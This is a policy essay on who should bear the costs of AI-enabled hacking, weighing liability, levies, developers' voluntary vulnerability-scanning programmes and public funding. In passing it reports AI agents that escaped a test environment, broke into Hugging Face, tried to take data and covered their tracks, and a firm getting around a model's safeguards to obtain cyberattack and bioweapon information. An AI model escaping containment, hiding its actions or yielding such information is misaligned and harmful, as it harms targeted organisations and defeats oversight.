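Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Like the clinic with only $200,000 in assets, a developer has no financial reason to care about losses beyond what it owns. Weil would address this with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. A developer would pay them when its system did limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

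This works only if near misses are common. If insurers would cover at most $1 billion per incident and 1,000 near misses occurred for every catastrophe, courts could in principle charge developers for a $1 trillion catastrophe, $1 billion at a time. With only ten near misses, the limit would be $10 billion. Weil has also proposed compulsory liability insurance, with required coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

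Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give lawsuits a smaller role. They see tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks that developers impose on others.

Weil designed his proposal for catastrophes, where he thinks most of the expected harm lies, but most of his reasoning also applies to ordinary cybercrime. The label "abnormally dangerous" is the step most open to doubt, because so many people now use AI models every day. Weil could answer that only a few companies train the most capable models, even though many people use them.

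### Why courts may prefer negligence

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Courts can impose strict liability on useful activities, such as blasting rock, but usefulness gives a judge a reason to hesitate before making a careful company pay.

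Strict liability and negligence often lead to the same behavior. If a court knows about the $30 million safeguard and considers it reasonable, a developer that leaves it out is negligent and has to pay for the resulting break-ins. The rules differ when only the developer knows that the safeguard is possible, or when the sensible precaution is to delay the release. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to consider the safeguard or the delay, but under negligence it avoids liability if nobody can prove what it should have done. Calo acknowledges that accepted standards of AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove, but expects negligence liability to encourage better testing, as it has in computer security.

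Developers also have reasons to prefer a negligence standard. In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Weil objects that best practice may not be good enough.

A negligence case also depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. Legal experts expect this to be a central question, according to 정 (2026), in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*. The question became easier to answer in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had escaped a test environment, tried to take data and covered their tracks, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

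Several developers have since disclosed similar incidents. The attorney Elimu Kajunju said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that only the first company could claim it hadn't known such incidents were possible. Each public incident therefore makes the next negligence case easier to argue.

Victims may also not need to explain a model's inner workings. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Lior thinks that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or adapting a model may deserve a share.

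### The costs that lawsuits miss

The clinics can't sue over what they spend on protection, which is most of the cost in the example. If the developer had to compensate every hacked clinic, it would pay $100 million a year, and the clinics would still pay $200 million for protection.

This also weakens the developer's incentive to install the $30 million safeguard. The safeguard would bring campaigns back to one every five years, and the clinics could then stop buying protection. Without protection, however, they would lose an average of $100 million a year to break-ins. The developer would owe $100 million a year with or without the safeguard. Only the clinics would benefit, by spending less on protection, so even a strictly liable developer would save nothing by installing it.

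The result changes if clinics trust the compensation so much that they immediately stop buying protection. With one campaign a year, break-ins would cost $500 million, all of it charged to the developer. The developer would spend $30 million to reduce that to $100 million. If it couldn't reduce the losses because the gang could use another model, the total would be $200 million higher than when clinics protected themselves. Courts can discourage such neglect by reducing the damages awarded to careless victims, but then clinics have to pay for protection again.

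Punitive damages wouldn't solve this problem either. Even if a court treated a break-in at one clinic as a near miss for the other 9,999 and charged the developer accordingly, most of the money would go to the clinic that sued, not to the others that had paid for protection against the same attack.

LASST's suit comes closer to covering precaution costs, because LASST complains that the Hugging Face incident diverted work and resources. But LASST is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. Such an order could spare many targets future spending, though it wouldn't repay what they have already spent.

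### What a levy could raise

A levy doesn't depend on a victim, a culprit or a trial. Suppose the developer in the clinic example has $10 billion in annual revenue in the country. A 2% levy on that revenue would raise $200 million, the amount the clinics spend on protection. If the developer passed on the whole levy, a $20 monthly subscription would cost 40 cents more.

The same money would achieve more if the government spent some of it on shared repairs. The levy could pay for the $7 million repair to the appointment software and 27 others that cost the same, with $4 million left over.

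A flat levy gives the developer no incentive to install the safeguard, because it pays $200 million either way. The government could instead waive the levy for developers whose safeguards pass an independent test. The developer would then spend $30 million to save $200 million. The levy would raise nothing, but the clinics would no longer need the protection it was meant to fund. This works only if the test measures real resistance to misuse. Otherwise, the developer will spend its money on passing the test rather than on preventing misuse.

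The government also has to choose what to charge for, and each choice misses something.

| Basis of the levy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI models | Companies already keep the figures | Misses models that developers give away, and treats a writing assistant like a hacking tool |
| Computing used for training | Includes open-weight models trained in the country | Charges safety research too, and developers can train abroad |
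| Access to models with strong hacking skills | Falls on the riskiest use | Security staff need the same access |

The proposals closest to charging AI developers for defense costs have other purposes. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, support a tax that would make the public a co-owner of AI. A government could spend some of the revenue on cyber defense, but the tax wouldn't depend on how much damage AI does.

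*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. The leading AI companies would put their own money at risk, review one another's incidents, enforce shared standards and fund safety research together. Each company would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their failures. But an ordinary insurer pays only when its customers owe somebody money. Unless the pool did more than that, it would, like lawsuits, fail to cover what potential targets spend on protection.

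### When a criminal did the harm

A developer that knowingly leaves a safeguard against hacking weak has a poor excuse when a hacker takes advantage. Developers can object that the criminal caused the break-in and they only sold a general-purpose tool, and courts do sometimes excuse a careless party when someone else's crime comes between the carelessness and the harm. But courts may hold a landlord liable when a burglar comes through a lock the landlord failed to repair, because the lock was meant to prevent burglary. A safeguard against hacking has a similar purpose.

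The reply is weaker when the criminal's request looks innocent. Finding a flaw in PHP is the same task whether a security firm or a gang requests it. A developer might reasonably fail to tell which one is asking, and a negligence rule would often excuse the developer, whereas strict liability would make it pay anyway.

The Hugging Face incident does not raise this difficulty, because no criminal stood between OpenAI's agents and the victim. That makes it an easier case for courts than the cheap attacks most targets face, so a ruling against OpenAI would not settle whether a developer must pay when a customer uses its model to rob a clinic.

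Victims also have to find out which developer to sue. They may not be able to tell from an exploit which model helped write it, and the attacker may have used several models or none. A developer that keeps records of its customers' requests may be able to identify its part in an attack, but it has little reason to volunteer that information.

American courts have occasionally divided damages among companies without identifying which one caused the harm. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy sue several makers of the drug, each of which could owe damages in proportion to its market share. Those companies had sold essentially the same drug, but AI models differ in their safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay for attacks carried out with careless developers' models. A levy would avoid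 the need to identify the model used in each attack, but a flat levy would be unfair in the same way.

### Open-weight and foreign models

A criminal who uses an open-weight model pays its developer nothing. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the clinics' attackers can easily switch to such a model, the $30 million safeguard won't bring attacks back down to their old rate, and the developer that pays for it would protect hardly anyone.

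Weil replies that a court might still hold the developer of an open-weight model liable for harm done with it, even if someone has modified it. Foreign developers would also be liable for harm they cause in a country with strict rules, but a victim may struggle to collect if the company has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments. Such treaties would take time, and a government that sees its AI companies as a national asset might not sign one.

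The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, wrote a model bill for American states that would let victims seek damages from any party that supplied a harmful AI model. The bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. This exception protects developers from liability for other people's work. It might also let the developer of an open-weight model escape liability when a criminal removes the safeguards, if the court considers that a substantial change.

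Strict liability could also go too far. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) lists curtailing open-source development as a possible drawback. A company that can't supervise its model's users may stop releasing model files if it has to pay for any harm those users cause. A levy on revenue has the opposite effect, because it makes paid models more expensive and leaves free ones alone.

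A charge can still be useful despite both problems. If the best paid models are better at hacking than the free ones, safeguards on the paid models can delay the most capable attacks. That delay becomes less valuable as free models catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open-source models. OpenAI competes with those models, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

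### What defenders would lose

AI models also help people who protect computers, such as Calif's researchers in the PHP case. A developer that pays for the harm its model causes but gets no credit for these benefits may release too little.

Suppose that releasing a model is worth $50 million to its developer and customers together. Attackers use it to cause $80 million in losses and extra protection costs, while volunteers use it to repair free software, which saves website owners $60 million. The release leaves society $30 million better off. If the developer has to pay the full $80 million, it will withhold the model, even if it could collect the whole $50 million. If the government subtracts the $60 million benefit and charges $20 million, the release goes ahead.

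Weil is less worried about slowing AI down. He argues that customers will pay higher prices if a model's benefits exceed its risks, and that liability will hold back a release only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. This works when the people who benefit also pay, but less well for PHP, where millions of site owners gain from a repair without paying the developer whose model helped find the flaw.

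The benefit would be hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that an early repair prevented. Interested parties would also dispute the figure. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have argued in a letter that open-weight models strengthen defense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to its models and Nvidia sells the chips that run other people's models.

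A government could reduce the harm to defenders by exempting them from an access levy, if it can identify them. Liability is harder to adjust because its cost is less predictable. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that businesses may adopt AI more slowly as insurers withdraw from covering it. Kahn adds that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business, perhaps because a company liable for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself. In security, small firms like Calif could then have to compete with the developers whose models they use.

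### How American law protects gunmakers

Gunmakers also sell products that criminals misuse, but in the United States, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 largely shields manufacturers and dealers from lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Weil attributes the law to the politics of gun control, since Congress didn't want courts to restrict guns indirectly through liability.

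The protection has exceptions. Victims can sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation helped cause the harm. They can also sue a seller that supplied a gun to somebody it should have known was likely to misuse it and, in some cases, a manufacturer whose gun had a defective design. In 2022, insurers for the gunmaker Remington agreed to pay $73 million to families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting, who had sued over how the company marketed its rifle.

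Weil sees an important difference between guns and AI: developers can build safeguards against misuse, while nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. For hacking, the difference is smaller than he suggests, because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills from a model. A developer can still check who is asking and what they plan to attack, much as a gun dealer runs a background check.

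The exceptions also show why rules on sales matter. Surnow argues that liability for misuse becomes harder to defend when the government doesn't regulate distribution. A victim can point to the specific law a gun dealer broke by skipping a required check, but an AI developer that sells a capable model to a stranger may have broken no rule. A legal duty to check the customers of the most capable hacking models would give victims a clearer claim against a developer that ignored it, even if Congress protected developers in other cases.

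### American law in late 2026

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that it remains unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for preventing harm by their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others close to the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new rules. That leaves much of the responsibility to courts, which have few precedents to work from. Surnow notes that Anthropic faced no repercussions after attackers used its Claude model in a successful espionage campaign in 2025.

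Criminal law is a poor fit because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that someone knowingly entered a computer without permission. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't bring charges under the current law for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which no employee had told the agents to hack anyone.

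LASST filed its suit in California Superior Court on September 29, 2026, under the state's laws against unfair business practices and unauthorized access to data. It alleges that OpenAI had disabled its agents' safeguards against hacking. A California law signed in 2025 bars OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the company can still argue about what it knew and whether it caused the harm.

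State governments are investigating too. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. 정 reports that California's attorney general issued a subpoena to the company on October 1, and that Florida's asked a court to stop it from developing new models until an outside body has approved its safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission is examining possible harm to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. These cases could bring fines or orders, but it is doubtful that they would reimburse targets for their extra spending on protection.

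Victims have had some early success in cases about chatbots. A court let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes. AI companies have argued in such suits that a chatbot's words are protected speech, or that a federal law shielding online platforms from liability also protects the companies. Both arguments look weaker when an AI agent breaks into a computer, but courts have not settled the question.

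Congress has several proposals before it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A Senate Judiciary Committee summary mentions harm to businesses as well as consumers, which matters for hacked clinics. The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would instead impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

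Two later proposals respond to the hacking incidents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). This standard is close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to go further and adopt strict liability, though he also thought that existing state law could adapt (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

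### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing strict liability for software into law. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, also covers AI systems. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the technical evidence is too complex for the claimant to prove this fully, a court may presume a defect or a causal link.

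The directive also addresses some objections to charging developers. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue its importer or European representative. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use only for work or data they use professionally. A patient injured because hackers shut down a clinic might have a claim against an AI developer, if a court accepted that missing safeguards made the model defective. The clinic couldn't recover its lost income or the $20,000 cost of its protection this way. A separate proposal would have made negligence claims over AI easier for both businesses and individuals, but the European Commission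 withdrew it in 2025. A hacked business can therefore rely only on its contracts and national negligence law.

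## The case for voluntary help from AI developers

While courts and legislatures work out what AI developers owe hacked businesses, the largest developers have begun to help defenders voluntarily. They offer early access to their best models, free scans, credits (prepaid use of a model) and some cash, but accept no legal duty to pay. Much of the help goes to open-source software, which anyone may use for free and which volunteers often maintain. The programmes have found thousands of flaws, but maintainers have fixed far fewer because they still have to do most of that work themselves.

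### Why developers prefer to volunteer

Voluntary help can start at once. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations search for flaws with its restricted Mythos models. By late May, these organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). At that point, the EU's new liability rules were still more than six months from taking effect.

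Fixing a flaw even a few days sooner can matter. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a flaw in the Firefox browser that OpenAI staff found during safety tests of a new model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched it two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers break into software for prizes. Five of the six entries registered against Firefox were then withdrawn.

Developers also learn what a new model can do before anyone else does, so they can let defenders use the model before attackers have anything similar. A regulator would have to get the same information from the developer, and a court would usually hear of it only after an attack.

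Voluntary help doesn't require anyone to prove fault. When Calif audited PHP with OpenAI's models, it didn't matter whether OpenAI was to blame for the danger or which model an attacker might have used. Such help can also lower the cost of precautions, which the hypothetical clinics could not recover in court. If a developer helps remove the weakness in the clinics' appointment software, all 10,000 clinics can stop buying separate protection.

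A developer can also supply its own model cheaply. Anthropic set Glasswing participants' price at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. If computing costs Anthropic 40 cents per dollar of credit, an invented figure, the full $100 million would cost it $40 million. It would cost more if Anthropic's computers were full, because Anthropic would be turning away paying customers.

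### What each programme gives

| Programme | What it gives | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Access to Mythos models; up to $100 million in credits | Organizations that Anthropic selects |
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | $35 million in credits | Organizations that help open-source maintainers |
| OSS Scanner (Anthropic) | Free, repeated scans, with no human check of the results | Established open-source projects that apply |
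| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Access to security models | Defenders and security companies that OpenAI trusts |
| Patch the Planet (part of Daybreak) | A week of an engineer's time, patches, six months of ChatGPT Pro | Selected open-source projects |
| Alpha-Omega | Grants and tools, partly with developers' money | Open-source projects and foundations |
| Codename MDASH (GitHub and Microsoft) | Checked reports with proposed fixes | Six open-source projects |

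Glasswing's partners had the most success with their own code. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of free programs, scanned 230 collections of code in three days of August 2026 with capacity that Anthropic had donated. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that before the scans, committees from 75 projects wrote down what their software had to protect and which risks they had already accepted, and the foundation's security team reviewed each description. Scans that used a description cost about a fifth less and produced fewer findings that a maintainer would have to dismiss. Alpha-Omega, the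 project that paid for PHP's security engineer, contributed the tool for writing the descriptions. Anthropic provided $2.5 million of Alpha-Omega's funding.

OpenAI puts more human labor into its programme. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce every finding, discard duplicates and false alarms, and write patches to suit the maintainers. OpenAI said more than 30 projects had committed to take part. In the first week, the engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The running count has since reached 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, according to the firm's *From the maintainers*.

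GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft ran the smallest programme. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports. Seven researchers spent about two days on each project, checking the findings by hand and working out fixes, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached a released version.

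Advice costs less to give than these other kinds of help. More than 100 companies signed the August 2026 letter that told organizations to prioritize cyber defense. Signing cost the companies almost nothing, but potential targets have to spend money to follow the advice.

### How large the gifts are

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic's direct donations and other support under Glasswing totaled $4 million before the $35 million fund. Including that fund and the original credits, Anthropic has promised up to $139 million, 97% of it in credits for its own models.

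The hypothetical developer in the levy example has $10 billion in annual revenue. A gift of $139 million in one year, valued at list prices, would be 1.4% of that revenue, and less if valued at cost. The 2% levy would take $200 million in cash. The $4 million that Anthropic gave, mostly in cash, would be 0.04% of revenue.

The same sum is large for the recipients. It would have covered the PHP Foundation's 2025 spending more than four times over. Credits are harder for a small project to use. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) noted that "Credits are not maintainers" and that they help projects that already have people to run the model.

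### From worthless reports to too many good ones

curl is a free tool for transferring data, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the arrival of AI-written bug reports in unusual detail. In 2025 the reports were mostly a nuisance. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on Stenberg's blog, says that curl received about two security reports a week, roughly a fifth of them "AI slop", and that only 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. At those rates, the team spent somewhere between 30 and 240 hours of labor for every real vulnerability it learned about.

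curl had been paying rewards for valid reports, which tempted people to submit whatever a chatbot produced. It stopped on February 1, 2026. Within weeks, the reports had changed. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Many of the others described real bugs that an attacker couldn't use. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, but his figures for curl come from the project's own records.

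Maintainers have had to spend more time on vulnerability reports as the reports have improved. They can close a report as soon as they see that it refers to a function that doesn't exist, but a plausible one takes hours or days to assess, according to Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Most reports come without a fix, though writing one is usually quick once the team understands the problem.

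To ration its attention, the curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 except those from customers with paid support contracts, a policy Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In his October 24 newsletter, he wrote that about ten new reports a day had arrived for several days running that month. Even at half an hour per report, a week at that rate would take one person 35 hours.

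Since October 26, curl has handled flaws of low or medium severity, which make up over 90% of submissions, in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws "at the expense of existing curl users". Some of the burden that AI had placed on maintainers has therefore shifted to the potential targets.

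Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects frequent calls from people who dislike AI to ignore AI-assisted security reports. He says that invented reports have practically disappeared and that dismissing real flaws would leave curl's users exposed. The law doesn't require the curl team to fix flaws, but its reputation depends on doing so and its contracts with paying customers require it.

### Cheap to find, expensive to fix

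Anthropic has run into the same shortage of people. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on October 8, says that its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but that people had reviewed only about 6,000. Its public dashboard of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviewed, so the unreviewed backlog had grown by thousands.

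Most of the candidates are probably real, since outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the share that needs work is lower.

OSS Scanner reduces the wait by skipping the reviewers and sending the model's findings directly to projects that sign up, which check the findings themselves. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *OSS Scanner* that this solves Anthropic's problem, but that whether it solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have.

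Early results suggest that the scanner's reports are accurate but still need a lot of sorting. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers examined 97 severe findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and one invalid. When curl joined, it received 45 findings in a single file. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of November 14 that the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and regarded almost all the others as ordinary bugs. The results are compatible because the testers looked only at findings rated severe, and curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Stenberg had joined after Anthropic found a severe flaw in curl, so he evidently thought the extra sorting was worth it.

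Even when a report is accurate, somebody still has to repair the code. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted an early copy of the dashboard to a security mailing list. That copy allows a comparison over five months.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
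| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 flaws and maintainers patched 532. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Flaws seem more likely to be fixed when the reports come with patches. Maintainers had fixed 56% of the flaws in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot and accepted patches for 23% of the issues in Patch the Planet, while 12% of Anthropic's reported flaws had a known patch. The comparison is rough, since the pilot covered only six projects, all of which GitHub already funded, and the programmes count fixes differently. But a maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, told the pilot's organizers that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended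 on maintainers' limited time. Even Patch the Planet, which has professional engineers writing patches, did not yet have one for two-thirds of the issues it had found.

Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's business customers used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they controlled the software they were fixing, while open-source repairs usually have to wait for a volunteer.

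A free scan may cover little of the bill. In the example of the invented clinics, if $50,000 of the software maker's $2 million repair was for finding the weakness, a free scan would lower the total, including installation, from $7 million to $6.95 million. The scan could still be worth far more than that, since nobody can repair an unknown flaw. But if the maker can't afford the remaining $1.95 million, the clinics will have to keep buying protection even after the weakness is found.

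### Relying on a gift

Most of the help is temporary. Patch the Planet provides an engineer for a week, and Alpha-Omega's grant to PHP paid for a security engineer for six months. How often Anthropic scans a project depends partly on how many other projects want scans. A project that doesn't know whether it will get help next year would be unwise to hire anyone based on that help. Vulnerability reports will keep coming even if the help stops, because anyone with a capable model can produce them.

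AI developers could fairly reply that public money runs out too. The German agency that paid for PHP's 2024 audit funded two months of work. A grant that ends is better than none, and a developer that had to promise help forever might offer less. Those are good reasons to accept temporary help, but a maintainer would still need a salary for the following year.

AI developers also choose who gets their help. Glasswing began with Anthropic's launch partners and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. OSS Scanner favors established projects on which many others depend, and Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. The most overworked maintainers therefore get the least from it. Anthropic's reasoning is sensible, since a team that can't handle its existing reports needs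 more staff and won't benefit from another 45 reports, though it can still receive those that people have checked.

Concentrating on widely used software protects many people at once. A fix to curl protects small clinics and water utilities that will never qualify for any of these programmes, if somebody installs it. But a developer may overlook the obscure program that runs a small utility's pumps, and nobody is responsible for noticing. Developers also choose recipients partly to keep powerful models away from attackers, which makes a short list easier to justify.

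Some of the gifts are also marketing. Claude credits can only be spent on Claude, and a maintainer who comes to rely on ChatGPT Pro during six free months may start paying for it afterward. Microsoft presented its results together with a new security model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

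Anthropic says that publishing details of a flaw before a repair is ready would help attackers, so it follows the industry custom of usually waiting 90 days. In the meantime it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders check later that the details haven't been changed. This makes the list of findings harder to fake, but outsiders can't yet judge from the fingerprints how dangerous the unpublished flaws are.

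A patch that works is still useful if the company providing it has a commercial motive. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called the AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Recipients can also limit their dependence on one company, as Apache did by building its own scanning system so that it can swap one model for another. If help brings in customers, a developer has a reason to keep offering it, at least to projects that bring good publicity.

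Commercial motives do limit how much a developer will give. Suppose finishing the clinics' repair would earn a developer $500,000 worth of goodwill. It would donate a scan that costs it $5,000, but not the $1.95 million the repair still needs, even though the repair would save the clinics hundreds of millions. It would also know that rival developers, whose models the gang might be using, had paid nothing. Unlike a voluntary programme, which depends on companies' willingness to give, a compulsory levy would at least collect from those rivals.

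The developers have responded to some of this. Anthropic created its $35 million fund after the first wave of flaws came in faster than people could fix them, and it works with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort reports. OpenAI pays for engineers because it accepts that unchecked findings would add to maintainers' work.

They can also argue that the burden will be temporary. Anthropic expects future models to catch most flaws before software is released, once developers have worked through the existing ones. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, commented under Stenberg's April post that his team was clearing out bugs more than ten years old and expected fewer reports afterwards. If they are right, a few years of generous help might cover most of the problem. Stenberg is less sure, because the tools keep improving and programmers keep introducing flaws with new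 features. The curl project expected to announce at least six vulnerabilities with its April release, and by mid-November it had 18 to announce with its next release.

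## The case for public money

Bug reports will keep reaching volunteer maintainers after the free scans and six-month grants end. Supporters of public funding want governments to pay for the repairs, because everyone who uses the software benefits but few users would pay voluntarily. They also want governments to pursue attackers, cover losses too large for private insurers and help targets that can't afford protection. The United States already does some of each, but Congress has cut some of the funding, let some lapse and spent some on other things.

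### Repairs that nobody can sell

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. A fix to PHP meets both conditions. Another million sites can install it without using it up, and the PHP Foundation can't charge them because the language is free.

People tend to pay too little for public goods. In the clinic example, the $2 million repair would save each clinic about $30,000 a year, which is too little for any one clinic to fund the repair alone. They could split the bill at $200 each, but if the software is free, a clinic that contributes nothing gets the same repair, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A government can make all of them pay through taxes.

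The argument is weaker for commercial software. A company that sells the appointment software can add $200 to each clinic's bill, so public money would mostly spare the company or its customers an expense they could manage.

Warnings about new attacks fall in between. The federal government used to fund the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments with cybersecurity. After the funding ended in 2025, the center began charging for membership. A fee can exclude a small town that can't pay, even though sending it the warnings would cost almost nothing. Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring the money, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026).

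Even ordinary precautions protect other people. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, a trade group, writes that much of the benefit of a company's security is "an externality the firm cannot capture". His group wants government incentives for companies, so it has an interest in making that share sound large. But the effect is real, because hackers can use neglected servers to attack other sites.

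### Attackers that work for governments

Some attackers are states or work for them, and countries don't normally expect a business to defend itself against a foreign government. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, argue that governments must take the lead in assessing what hostile states could do with AI. AI companies know their own models, but an enemy may build something quite different, and some of the evidence is classified.

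A water utility that considers only its own losses also won't prepare for an attack meant to frighten a whole country. Most of the people frightened would not be its customers, so the utility has no reason to spend money on their behalf.

This comparison with military defense has limits. An air force can stop a bomber before it reaches a town, but a government usually can't install a patch on a hospital's computers. The hospital also has to keep out ordinary thieves, who use many of the same weaknesses. The threat from state attackers is therefore a good reason for the public to pay part of the cost of defense, but not all of it.

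### Targets that the public already pays for

Public hospitals and water systems get their money from taxes or fees, so the public will pay for their protection in any case, and the choice is how widely to spread the cost. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If Congress paid for the $20,000 of monitoring in the earlier example for every system, the total would be $1 billion, or less than $8 per American household on average. Households in large cities would pay more than the few cents each that monitoring their own systems would cost, while households in the smallest towns would pay much less than they would alone.

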